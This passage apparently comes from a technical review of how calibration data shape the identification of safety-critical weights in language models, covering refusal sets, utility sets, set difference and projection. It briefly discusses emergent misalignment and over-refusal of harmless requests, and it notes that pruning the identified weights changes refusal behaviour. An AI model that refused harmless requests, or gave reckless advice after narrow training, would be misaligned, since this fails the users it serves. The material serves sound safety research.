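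The problem is more serious when the model being scored has little safety training. Orgad and colleagues describe Mistral-7B-Instruct as lacking explicit alignment training. Llama-2 refusals can still produce a ranking of Mistral's weights, because any text produces activations and gradients, but that ranking may reflect how Mistral processes refusals it would rarely write.

### Which pairs to keep

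Even a well-aligned model sometimes complies with a harmful request, and including a compliant answer in the safety set would give high scores to weights that help the model comply. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only responses that declined the request. Chhabra and Khalili describe the same filter as deleting any instruction that Llama-2 did not decline.

Keeping only the requests a model refuses makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the requests on which the model's safety training failed. This loses very little if the model refuses nearly everything, but it could reshape the set for other models. *Imprint Reader* (2026) reports that the unaltered Qwen3-14B model refused 57.9 percent of its test requests. If a researcher filtered similar requests this way, about four in ten would disappear, and those left would be the ones this model refuses most readily. The selection is even odder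 when a researcher studies Llama 3 with a set filtered using Llama-2, because the choice of requests then depends on Llama-2's failures.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) keeps both safe and unsafe outputs, sorted by a safety classifier, and adapts Wanda to score weights on both. A user can replace the classifier with one for another property, such as truthfulness or bias. Using a classifier avoids treating refusal as the only sign of safety, but any mistakes it makes will affect the scores.

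### Which part of the text counts

Most of these methods, including the 2026 one in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, score only the response. If the model detects harm while processing the request, the activations involved can therefore affect the Wanda score only through their influence on the response. SNIP can also take the processing of the request into account, because the gradient of the loss on the response passes through it.

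Wei and colleagues then asked how much of the response to include. Earlier research had found that the opening judgement, such as "Sure" or "I am sorry", strongly affects what a model writes next, so they made one version of the set with whole refusals and another with only the opening judgement. The sequences averaged 176 tokens in the first version and 49 in the second. Wei and colleagues do not specify whether these figures include the request, but either way the whole refusals are about 127 tokens longer on average, and the extra text is mostly explanation and offers of other help.

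The explanation that follows a refusal's opening can have a large effect on a Wanda score, which uses the norm of each input over all the tokens. Suppose the opening has 14 tokens and the explanation has 126. One input is 3 throughout the opening and 0 afterwards, so its norm is $\sqrt{14 \times 9} \approx 11.2$. Another is 0 during the opening and 1 throughout the explanation, so its norm is $\sqrt{126} \approx 11.2$. The two norms are equal over the whole refusal, although only the first input is active when the model declines. If the dataset kept only the opening, the second input's norm would be zero.

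Wei and colleagues used two versions of the examples, one with whole refusals and one with only their opening judgements, to find the most safety-relevant weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Removing the weights chosen with either version produced much the same trade-off between refusals and general accuracy. They conclude that the opening judgement is as effective as the whole refusal for this purpose. However, the comparison measures only how the altered models behave, and two quite different sets of weights could produce similar trade-offs.

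The versions did differ at the bottom of the ranking. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights least relevant to safety, the model's resistance to two kinds of attack changed more with the opening-only version. They do not explain why, but the subtraction of utility weights may account for the difference. An explanation of why fraud is harmful is ordinary helpful prose, so the weights used to produce it probably rank high on the utility set too. The method would then subtract them from the top of the safety ranking in both versions. Wei and colleagues do not use the utility set when they remove the least relevant weights, so the explanation can still affect which weights are removed.

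*LSSF* deals with another imbalance between tokens. Before looking for the main patterns in a layer's outputs, it subtracts the mean of each token's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Every token then contributes the same total amount, so one token with extreme activations cannot determine the result. Long refusals still count for more than short ones because they contain more tokens.

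### Chat template or plain text

Chat models work best with their chat template, but Orgad and colleagues got better scores from text without it and used plain text for both of their sets. They suspect that scoring with the template partly picks out weights that process its markup.

This could happen even though the loss covers only the response. The response depends on everything before it, including the markup, so the gradient reaches weights that process the markup. The subtraction should remove template weights, since the template would appear in both sets, but a modest number that escape it could still fill much of the selection, because Orgad and colleagues select at most about one weight in 100,000. Orgad and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis. The advantage of plain text may not hold for other scores, since Wanda scores that ignore the request's activations should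 be less affected by markup in the prompt.

Plain text also has a drawback, because the model may behave differently without its template. In one of Chhabra and Khalili's tests, the original Llama-2 chat model had an attack success rate of 0.6 percent with the markup that normally surrounds a request and 27 percent without it. For Llama 3, the rate was about 5 percent either way. The calibration data supply the refusal, so the model does not have to generate it. Still, Llama-2 refuses much less reliably on plain text, and the scores may not reflect the weights that connect the template to refusing.

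### Refusing and sounding like a refusal

A typical safety set consists of single, direct requests in English, each followed by a stock refusal. A weight can score high on this set because it helps the model decide to refuse, or because it helps the model write phrases like "I cannot" and "illegal or unethical". Every example contains both the decision and the wording, so the set cannot be used to separate the two effects. Subtracting the weights that score high on the utility set removes those for general English, but it may leave those for the style of refusals, because ordinary instructions rarely call for an apology.

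Orgad and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they applied their signed score to refusals and it did not properly isolate the weights that control refusing. They got a better result by using harmful answers and looking for weights that work against them. A weight that only helps phrase an apology is not especially likely to work against a harmful answer, so this approach depends less on how refusals are worded. It depends more on how the harmful answers are worded, so that set may have a similar problem.

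Two methods from 2026 don't use fixed refusals. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a function to score the safety of the model's responses to harmful requests, then estimates how changing a weight would change the expected score. All wordings that the function rates as safe count equally.

A numerical rating can also capture partial compliance, where a model refuses some of a request or gives a vague version of what the user wanted. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a partial answer 0.5 and a full harmful answer 0. If changing one weight turns 10 in 100 refusals into partial answers, the average safety score falls by 0.05. If changing another turns the same number into full answers, the average falls by 0.10. A measure that only counts refusals would treat the two weights alike. With a numerical rating, however, the quality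 of the ranking depends on how well the scoring function distinguishes vague answers from dangerous ones.

*Imprint Reader* computes gradients on sentences in which a model, the Reader, claims to have learned something, rather than on harmful requests or refusals. In one target, the Reader claims to have learned to maintain safety boundaries and refuse harmful requests, and in the other, to relax its tendency to refuse. The researchers used these gradients to select whole rows of the weight matrices for removal. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate was 57.9 percent before the removal, 64.1 percent after removal with the first target, and 55.4 percent with the second. Both changes were in the intended direction but small, and the researchers measured them by searching for fixed refusal phrases. The altered models produced almost no garbled text, whereas those altered with Wanda and ActSVD produced a lot.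 Using a general statement about safety may identify some of the right weights without relying on the stock wording of refusals, but the statement's own wording also affects which weights are selected.

### Contrasting harmful and harmless requests

Another way to avoid stock refusals is to leave out the responses and compare how the model processes harmful and harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili use such a contrast to find a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses. They take 160 harmful instructions from four collections and 160 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. With 128 of each, they compute

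$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x),$$

where $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ is the harmless set and $h(x)$ is the list of activations for request $x$ at a particular layer and token position. This gives many candidate directions, one for each layer and position. They use the remaining 32 requests from each set to find the candidate that best controls refusal when they change the activations along it.

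Anything the two sets have in common cancels out in the subtraction. Suppose the average activations are $(5, 3, 4)$ for the harmful requests and $(5, 0, 1)$ for the harmless ones, so the difference is $(0, 3, 3)$. The first number, which cancels out, might reflect English instructions. The second might reflect harm, and the third might reflect questions about computer security, which are common in the harmful set and rare in the harmless one. The subtraction cannot separate harm from computer security. If the harmless set contained many questions about computer security, its average might be $(5, 0, 4)$, and the difference would be $(0, 3, 0)$.

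The harmless requests determine what the contrast measures as much as the harmful ones do. Behrouzi and colleagues checked whether they would select the same neurons with harmful prompts from a different source, but they kept the harmless prompts fixed. Those all come from one collection of reasoning problems, so the check could not detect whether the selected neurons reflect a general difference between reasoning problems and other kinds of request.

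Orgad and colleagues generated harmless counterparts of harmful requests to test whether their models could tell the two apart. A calibration set built from such pairs would give a better contrast because the subject would stay nearly constant. Li and colleagues describe a method, SafeLayer, that uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind that cause over-refusal. It first looks for the layers where the model's internal representations of harmful and ordinary requests begin to diverge. It then narrows the range by scaling those layers and observing how the model's replies to the dangerous-sounding requests change. Li and colleagues could not reproduce this second stage, so its effectiveness is unclear. The idea of using dangerous-sounding requests is still useful, because they share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones and differ mainly in whether the model should refuse.

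A contrast, like a probe, can favour weights that detect harm over those that make the model act on it. Chhabra and Khalili therefore test how each candidate direction affects refusals, which a probe's accuracy does not measure.

### Other languages and images

Li and colleagues note that their safety sets are mostly in English, and they leave multilingual data to future work. An English set would be enough if a model used the same weights to refuse in every language. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) makes roughly this claim, describing safety information in multilingual models as language-agnostic based on gradient scores.

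Two papers from 2026 give a more divided picture, identifying safety neurons separately for each language. *Who Transfers Safety?* then looks for neurons shared between languages with plentiful training data and languages with less. This shared group is very small, but suppressing it made models less safe in several of the languages with less data at once, and strengthening it made their safety more consistent. *Who Bridges Safety?* excludes the neurons that mainly serve harmless tasks in each language, then traces which of the remaining ones tend to be active together in neighbouring layers. Disrupting these pathways affected refusals more than disrupting random pathways of the same size.

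An English safety set can therefore identify neurons that matter in other languages, but determining which neurons are shared requires sets in at least two languages. An English set may also miss neurons that matter only in other languages. Additional sets are needed most in less well-resourced languages, where models are more vulnerable.

Orgad and colleagues provide evidence that English examples can be used to find weights involved in harmful answers across languages. They scored weights on English requests with harmful answers, then tested the altered models on requests translated into nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell in every language, with the average dropping from 0.085 to 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.066 to 0.017 for the largest Qwen model. However, the starting values were low, and machine-translated requests keep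 the content and style of the English originals, so the test does not cover harms specific to a region or culture.

Safety sets can also include images. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, score the weights of models that process both text and images. As in the text-only studies, they record activations only from the response. Their safety set pairs unsafe images and matching unsafe instructions with refusals, and their utility set pairs safe images and safe instructions with reasonable answers. Every example is therefore unsafe in both image and text or in neither. No example combines an innocent image with a harmful instruction, or is harmful only when the image and text are taken together.

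### Conversations, advice and actions

Most safety sets also consist of single requests, but harmful intent can emerge gradually over a conversation. Orgad and colleagues tested longer contexts by placing harmful requests after many invented exchanges in which an assistant had already complied with other harmful requests. In two Qwen models, removing weights chosen from single requests reduced harmfulness by more than 90 percent even after 256 such exchanges. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness fell only from 0.43 to 0.24, and after 16 exchanges the altered model scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the original. The single requests evidently missed something that Llama uses in long contexts. The invented exchanges only roughly imitate a real conversation, but they show that success on single requests may not carry over to longer ones.

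A model can also respond unsafely to a harmless request. Orgad and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They used three collections of 6,000 examples each, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The questions can be innocent, so refusing to answer would usually be wrong. For each collection, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, had it answer the questions from the other 1,000, and used those answers to score the original model's weights.

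Removing these weights before the narrow training made the model less likely to develop the wider misbehaviour, but removing the weights identified using harmful requests did not. Both sets of examples represent behaviour that people would call unsafe, yet a weight ranking from one did not work for the other. If a safety set is built from refusals to criminal requests, there is little reason to expect its top-ranked weights to also keep a model from giving reckless medical advice.

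Choosing examples is also difficult for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, for instance by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. An agent may behave safely by asking for permission or by stopping halfway through a task that began innocently. The example would then be a long record of actions and results, and the decision that needs scoring might take up only a few tokens near the end.

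No published ranking of weights appears to use a safety set made of real multi-turn conversations or agents' actions. *S3LoRA* (2025) comes fairly close, since it presents a method for making models safer when engineers adapt them to plan an agent's steps. But the method uses a measure called spectral sharpness to prune whole layers of a LoRA adapter, and does not rank individual weights on examples of safe and unsafe actions.

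## Choosing the examples that stand for general utility

The utility set determines which weights are excluded from the safety region, so ideally it would cover everything a model can do besides refuse, but researchers usually fill it with short instructions from one collection. Wei and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a tidied version of the Alpaca instructions and answers. They deleted pairs containing sensitive phrases, which left 45,874 pairs averaging about 119 tokens, and sampled 128 of these to compute the scores. Orgad and colleagues still used Alpaca in 2026, also without its safety-related prompts.

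A sample of this kind contains only about 15,000 tokens. The customary set in compression research, 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, contains about 262,000.

### Alternatives to Alpaca

The most common alternative is web text, usually from C4, a cleaned crawl of English websites. It covers many subjects and roughly resembles a model's training data, but it mostly lacks the question-and-answer form of a chat. Researchers once used the Pile, a large collection of training text, for the same purpose, but it is no longer available because of copyright violations. They can also take examples from a particular task, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, or generate text with the model itself.

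In *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization*, Goel, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compared Alpaca with C4 and with Slim Orca, another instruction collection. They removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B using 50 examples from each source to guide the pruning, fine-tuned the smaller models, and measured how much of the original performance they kept on 18 tasks. With the 2SSP pruning method, the models kept 79.1 percent with Alpaca, 72.9 percent with Slim Orca and 67.5 percent with C4. With the researchers' own method, they kept between 81.8 and 82.6 percent with all three sources. Alpaca is therefore a reasonable default, but how much the choice matters depends on the pruning method. Fine-tuning probably also hid some of the damage from pruning.

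### Averages hide what a source leaves out

Williams and Aletras published the first large study of the question in 2023. They drew ten samples from each of five sources and used them to compress nine models with four methods, producing 1,800 compressed models. The choice of source could make a substantial difference. Vicuna-7B, pruned with SparseGPT, averaged 56.3 percent accuracy with a filtered web crawl and 52.7 percent with news articles. However, no source was best in every case, and with some methods the sources differed by only a few tenths of a point. The sources were mostly English prose and the tests mostly measured common sense, so the study was unlikely to reveal a source that protected one ability at the expense of another.

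In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared 15 single sources of calibration data with several mixtures, always using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They pruned models to as much as 60 percent sparsity, meaning that 60 percent of the weights were zero. They measured each ability by retention, the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, pruned with SparseGPT to 60 percent sparsity. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the "general" tests cover word prediction and trivia.

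| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The two commonsense tests alone do not show how much the choice of calibration strategy matters. Average accuracy on them varied by only 2.85 points across four strategies, but the model calibrated with C4 lost almost all its ability to write code.

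An average over more abilities can also mislead, because gains in some abilities offset losses in others. When Xu and colleagues pruned the same model with Wanda, using calibration data from four sources one at a time, the overall averages were all between 34.0 and 34.9, but retention of general ability and of code each varied by about 7 points across the sources.

The balanced mixture takes 32 sequences each from pools of general text, common sense, code and mathematics. With SparseGPT, its lead over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30 percent sparsity to 18.8 points at 60 percent, where it also scored 8.8 points higher than MetaMath, the best single source. It also scored highest on benchmarks that were not used to build the sets, and on a 70-billion-parameter model. The exact proportions mattered little, since similar mixtures scored within 1.5 points of one another. But the mixture preserved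 mathematical ability less well than MetaMath did, presumably because only a quarter of it was mathematics.

*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) also recommends mixing language, code and mathematics, on the grounds that a single domain biases the scores towards its own features. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a pruned Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images, did poorly on chart questions when calibrated only on general image descriptions and conversations. Calibrating on 700 of these general examples and 300 chart problems raised its score on a chart benchmark by 13.9 points, without a substantial loss on the other benchmarks.

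### How much of this concerns the ranking

SparseGPT uses the calibration examples twice, first to choose which weights to remove and then to adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Its results therefore depend on both how well it ranks the weights and how well it adjusts them. Wanda only chooses which weights to remove and leaves the rest unchanged, so its results are closer to what a safety study needs to measure.

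For Llama 3.1 8B, the sources mattered much less with Wanda, where overall averages ranged from 34.0 to 38.5, than with SparseGPT, where they ranged from 40.0 to 58.8. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the source mattered a lot even with Wanda. Calibrating with C4 preserved 28.2 percent of the model's mathematical ability and 8.7 percent of its coding ability, while the balanced mixture preserved 47.7 and 46.1 percent. Because Wanda doesn't adjust the weights it keeps, these differences must come from which weights it kept. A utility ranking can therefore depend heavily on which abilities the examples use.

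Quantization appears to be less sensitive than pruning to the choice of calibration data. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) replaced C4 with a set of mathematics and science problems. This raised a pruned Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9 to 55 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for the original model. The new set included GSM8K problems, so part of the gain may come from the match in format. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models, possibly because quantization does not remove any weight entirely. Wanda and SNIP are both pruning scores, so safety results that rely on them probably also depend on the calibration set.

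There is also some evidence that broad web text is enough. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b by removing whole experts instead of single weights. Experts are small sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Calibrating with C4, a collection of web text, gave an average score of 0.503 on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test, and calibrating with a set of mathematics problems gave 0.497. Each source gave the better score on the test it resembled more. However, both pruned models scored higher than the original, which averaged 0.464, so the experiment provides little evidence about which abilities pruning destroys. The result is also preliminary and concerns one model.

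### Text written by the model itself

Web text is meant to stand in for a model's training data, which developers rarely publish. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) instead generate calibration text with the model itself. They give it only the start-of-text token and sample one token at a time, adding another text if one ends before 2,048 tokens. They use no prompt because it would introduce their own assumptions about the training data. For multilingual models, they restrict the first token to common English words because their tests are in English.

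Calibrating on text the model had generated itself worked about as well as calibrating on real text. With SparseGPT, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.8 percent with its own text and 54.8 percent with C4. Phi-2 did better with its own text, averaging 56.4 percent compared with 54.3 percent with C4. Another language model had written much of Phi-2's training data, so web text may have been an especially poor substitute for that data.

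Text that a model generates without a prompt reflects what it tends to write, which may include little code or mathematics. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 60 percent sparsity using such text for calibration, the model kept only 26.4 percent of its coding ability and 19.0 percent of its mathematical ability. They therefore developed IGSP, which prompts the model separately for each of their four kinds of text. It keeps texts that are about as predictable to the model as real examples of the same kind, and favours those that add new four-word sequences.

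With SparseGPT, IGSP reached an overall average of 57.1, close to the 58.8 of the balanced mixture of real text, and on Qwen2.5-7B it slightly outperformed that mixture. Generating the four kinds of text but choosing examples at random gave only 49.2, so careful selection helped as well as coverage.

The preference for new sequences came from a comparison of the 15 single sources. Sources that repeated four-word sequences more often preserved general ability less well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 under Wanda. This correlation was the only one of 48 that remained significant after Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Sources that were harder for the model to predict also tended to preserve general ability better and mathematics or code worse, but that pattern was not significant after the correction.

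### Some layers and neurons depend more on the source

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares the order in which ShortGPT would prune layers from three models. ShortGPT removes whole layers, starting with those that least change the direction of the activations passing through them. For Qwen3-8B, the first four layers it would remove were 20, 17, 21 and 18 when calibrated on books, and 2, 3, 1 and 5 when calibrated on competition mathematics problems. Only six of the ten lowest-ranked layers were the same for both sources.

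For Llama 3.1 8B, the same ten layers ranked last with either source, although their order changed slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialised reasoning models are more sensitive, but three models are too few to establish this. The scoring method also matters, since LaCo, which merges similar layers, was much steadier than ShortGPT.

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, found similar differences between neurons. They ranked the neurons within each feed-forward layer using two sources and calculated how far each one moved,

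$$d_i = \frac{|r_A(i)-r_B(i)|}{N-1},$$

where $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are the neuron's ranks and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 1,001 neurons, one that moved from 50th to 550th place would have a drift of 0.5. When they drew a new sample from the same source, the median rank correlation was 0.98. When they switched between Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection that is mainly newspaper text, it fell to 0.62. Some neurons hardly moved and others moved a long way.

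The utility ranking could be almost identical across two samples of Alpaca and still change considerably with another source of ordinary English, so a high correlation between the samples would not show that the ranking is general. Scoring the neurons on a second source would at least identify those whose rank depends on the choice of source.

### From a missing ability to a false safety weight

In a safety study, the subtraction protects only the weights that rank high on the utility set. If that set contains no mathematics, a weight that matters mainly for mathematics may rank low on it and go unprotected. If that weight also ranks high on the safety set, the method will count it as a safety weight, and removing it will make the model worse at mathematics.

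Xu and colleagues measured the first part of this, the loss of abilities that the calibration set left out. They left safety to future work, so the second part is an inference from how the subtraction works. The effect may also be a different size for a safety region, which usually contains a few percent of the weights or less, because their largest differences came from removing 60 percent.

If the utility set leaves out an ability, weights for that ability can be mistaken for safety weights only if the safety set also uses some of them. Refusals contain no algebra, so many algebra weights should score low on the safety set and stay out of the safety region even if the utility set has no algebra. Wanda is a partial exception because it selects the top few percent of weights in every row, including rows that have little to do with refusing. The weights most likely to be mislabeled are those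 for abilities that refusals use and ordinary instructions rarely do, such as discussing law and ethics, disagreeing with the user, or suggesting other places to find help.

Filtering by phrases could make this gap wider. If the list of phrases included "illegal", for example, the filter would delete an innocent answer about the history of alcohol prohibition along with any refusals. Researchers need some filter, because a refusal left in the utility set would give high utility scores to the safety-relevant weights they are trying to find. But a filter that deletes only refusals would leave more ordinary discussion of crime and danger in the set.

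### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The usual utility set has few such requests, and this gap is more serious than most. Dangerous subjects and refusals nearly always occur together in the safety set and are both rare in the utility set, so comparing the two sets cannot separate weights that respond to dangerous subjects from weights that produce refusals.

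The table shows how three kinds of weight would be expected to score.

| What the weight responds to | Safety set | Usual utility set | Harmless requests that sound harmful, with helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences | High | High | High |
| Words such as "kill" or "attack" | High | Low | High |
| Declining a request | High | Low | Low |

Subtracting the usual utility set removes only the first kind, so the other two both look specific to safety. If the utility set also included the alarming but harmless requests, the subtraction would remove the second kind too.

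This argument is based on the design of the sets, not on a measured result. The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who saw refusals of harmless finance questions rise even though they had used Alpaca to protect general ability. They attribute the rise to a link between the weights they removed and the subjects the model has learned to refuse. That explanation is compatible with a gap in the utility set, since examples of good answers on those subjects might have protected some of the weights.

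One objection to including harmless questions about dangerous subjects in the utility set is that noticing danger is part of behaving safely, so a weight that responds to "attack" may belong in the safety region. Whether to include them depends on what the researcher wants to find. Including them narrows the safety region to weights that matter for refusing but not for answering such questions. A researcher who wants every weight involved in a refusal can leave them out, but should expect that removing the resulting region will also affect harmless requests.

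The answers also need checking. If the model being studied writes them, it may refuse some requests by mistake, and the weights for refusing would then rank as important for utility. The researcher also has to keep the requests used to score the weights separate from those used later to measure over-refusal.

### Length, format and author

The two sets can also differ in ways unrelated to safety, such as sequence length. In Wei and colleagues' data, the sequences with whole refusals are about 1.5 times as long as those in the utility set, while those with only the opening judgement are less than half as long as the utility sequences. Wei and colleagues measured these lengths but not their effect on the ranking. A small calculation shows how length alone could change a Wanda ranking.

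Suppose one input to a layer has the value 3 on the first 10 tokens of any reply and 0 afterwards, while another has the value 1 on every token. The weights on the two inputs are the same size. In a refusal of 20 tokens, the first input has a norm of $\sqrt{10\times 9}\approx 9.5$ and the second has a norm of $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$, so the first weight ranks higher. In a helpful answer of 100 tokens, the first norm is still 9.5 but the second is 10, so the second weight ranks higher. Both inputs follow the same pattern in the two sets, but the first weight would look more important for safety than for utility because the start of the reply makes up a larger share of the refusal.

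Format can have a similar effect. Refusals are usually short first-person paragraphs that repeat the same phrases, while answers to ordinary instructions may be lists, poems, code or single words. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, repetitive text preserved general ability less well, perhaps because it gives a narrower picture of a model's activity. They did not test refusals, however. Web text would differ from refusals even more, because it has no user request or reply.

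The responses in the safety and utility sets may also come from different sources. Wei and colleagues' refusals come from Llama-2, but Alpaca is older than Llama-2, so its answers must come from elsewhere. For the 7-billion-parameter model that generated the refusals, the safety set contains its own typical wording, while the utility set contains wording from another source. A weight that supports the model's typical wording could rank higher on the safety set even if it had no particular connection with refusing. This can happen without anyone knowing what is typical of the model's wording, so it is harder to notice than a difference in subject matter.

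These differences also affect how much an overlap between rankings can show. Orgad and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-14B, the weights for answers about malware overlap substantially with those for answers about physical harm, but the weights for harmful answers barely overlap with those for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They conclude that different kinds of harm share weights that are separate from those for harmless tasks. But the two harmful sets also share an author and a style, while trivia answers are typically a few words long, so some of the contrast may come from these differences in authorship, style and length. Their finding that removing the weights for one kind of harm also reduces other kinds is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing harmful answers with trivia.

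A better-matched utility set would contain the studied model's own answers to harmless instructions, with the same format as the safety set and replies of similar length. Some instructions would concern dangerous subjects, and others would ask for mathematics, code or advice. Even with this matching, the refusals will always be more alike than the helpful answers, because a model can decline many different requests in nearly the same words.

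## Separating safety weights from utility weights

After scoring the weights on both sets, a researcher must combine the two rankings to identify a single region. Wei and colleagues use set difference for individual weights and orthogonal projection for weight directions. Set difference either keeps or drops each weight, while projection can remove part of a direction.

### Set difference

The researcher chooses two percentages, $q$ for safety and $p$ for utility. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$ percent of weights by safety score and $S^u(p)$ is the top $p$ percent by utility score, the utility-isolated safety region is

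$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p),$$

which means every weight on the first list that is not on the second. Wei and colleagues draw up both lists row by row, as Wanda does.

In the earlier Wanda example, three weights of sizes 2, 0.5 and 1 had safety scores of 2, 3 and 1 and utility scores of 8, 0.5 and 2. Suppose each list holds only the weight with the highest score. The safety list then contains the second weight and the utility list contains the first, so removing the utility weights from the safety list leaves the second weight.

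Now suppose the researcher adds some harmless prompts with refusal-like answers to the utility set, such as requests for a letter declining an invitation. If those answers strongly activate the second input, the utility norms might change from 4, 1 and 2 to 4, 18 and 2, making the utility scores 8, 9 and 2. The second weight now ranks first for both safety and utility, so the set difference is empty, even though the model has not changed.

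The cut-offs can also produce odd results. If the safety list had room for two weights, it would contain the second and the first. Subtracting the new utility list, which contains only the second, would leave the first as the "safety" weight, even though its utility score of 8 is just below the 9 that would have removed it. Set difference depends only on which side of the cut-off a weight falls, so a score of 8 has the same effect as a score of zero.

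Raising $q$ adds candidate safety weights, and raising $p$ removes more of them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, using SNIP scores with both percentages at 1, the set difference contained 0.63 percent of the weights, so 37 percent of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. Raising $p$ to 2 removed 54 percent of the top safety weights. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlaps would be about 1 and 2 percent.

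The figures of about 3 percent of the weights and 2.5 percent of the directions come from limits that Wei and colleagues set on their search. They tried many combinations of cut-offs and compared those that stayed under 3 percent of the weights, or under 100 of the 4,096 directions. The results show that regions of this size were large enough to matter for refusals, but not how many safety weights the model has in total. Wei and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same refusal and accuracy tests that they report, which probably makes the separation look somewhat cleaner than it would on new tests.

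### Projection

Set difference does not work for weight directions, because the directions from the two sets rarely coincide. A safety direction usually lies at some angle to the utility directions, so it is partly shared. Let $P_s$ be the projection that keeps the part of a layer's output lying in the top safety directions, and $P_u$ the same for utility. The safety-specific part of the weight matrix $W$ is then

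$$\Delta W = (I - P_u)\,P_s\,W .$$

Reading from the right, $W$ produces the output, $P_s$ keeps its safety part, and $I-P_u$ discards whatever lies in the utility directions.

Take a layer with two outputs, where the main safety pattern is $(1,1)$ and the main utility pattern is $(1,0)$. Then

$$P_s = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-P_u=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=(I-P_u)P_s=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

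The output $(2,2)$ lies entirely along the safety pattern. $M$ turns it into $(0,2)$, the part outside the utility direction, and applying $M$ again gives $(0,1)$. A projection would leave its own output $(0,2)$ unchanged, so $M$ is not a projection, even though it is the product of two. Such a product is a projection only if the order of the two steps makes no difference. For two single directions, this requires them to be parallel or at right angles.

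Consider the output $(2,0)$, which lies entirely along the utility pattern. $M$ turns it into $(0,1)$, so a layer without $\Delta W$ would produce $(2,-1)$ instead. The utility component is still 2. The method never changes this component, because everything it removes is at right angles to the utility directions. But the output now has a second component, which may affect later layers. Projection therefore preserves the protected patterns exactly but does not guarantee that helpful answers stay the same.

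The angle between a safety direction and the utility direction determines how much of the safety direction remains. At 45 degrees, about 71 percent of its length remains, and at 10 degrees only about 17 percent. The number of directions chosen on each side plays the same role as $p$ and $q$. The result can't have more independent directions than the safety set supplied, or more than the utility set left unprotected, so protecting every direction leaves nothing.

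### How much the rankings overlap

With both percentages at 5, the difference contained 2.41 percent of the weights in Wei and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The two lists must therefore have shared 2.59 percent of all weights, an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.35. Two random lists of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.03.

For directions, Wei and colleagues compare the top 100 from each set using a measure of subspace similarity,

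$$\phi = \frac{\|U_u^\top U_s\|_F^2}{\min(k_u,k_s)},$$

where the columns of $U_u$ and $U_s$ are the utility and safety directions and $k_u$ and $k_s$ are their numbers. It is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the span of the other and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-output example it is 0.5. Two random sets of 100 directions among 4,096 would score about 0.02.

Both measures varied a lot between layers, and both were lower in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers encode more differentiated behaviour. The pattern holds for both weights and directions, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one measure, although they tested only one model.

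The overlap between safety and utility weights also depends on the coordinates used to represent them. Kim and colleagues rewrite each weight matrix in terms of the main activation patterns during refusals. They tested this on 256 refusal examples and 256 school mathematics problems not used for scoring. They selected the top 10 percent of coefficients by safety score and measured the share of the layers' input activity that those coefficients received. In the ordinary coordinates, the share was 32.1 percent for refusals and 28.7 percent for mathematics, a ratio of 1.12. In the new coordinates, the shares were 53.0 and 35.9 percent, a ratio of 1.48. The selection therefore became more specific to refusals, although it also captured more of the mathematics activity. Kim and colleagues don't describe this as complete separation, and some of the contrast may be between prose and arithmetic.

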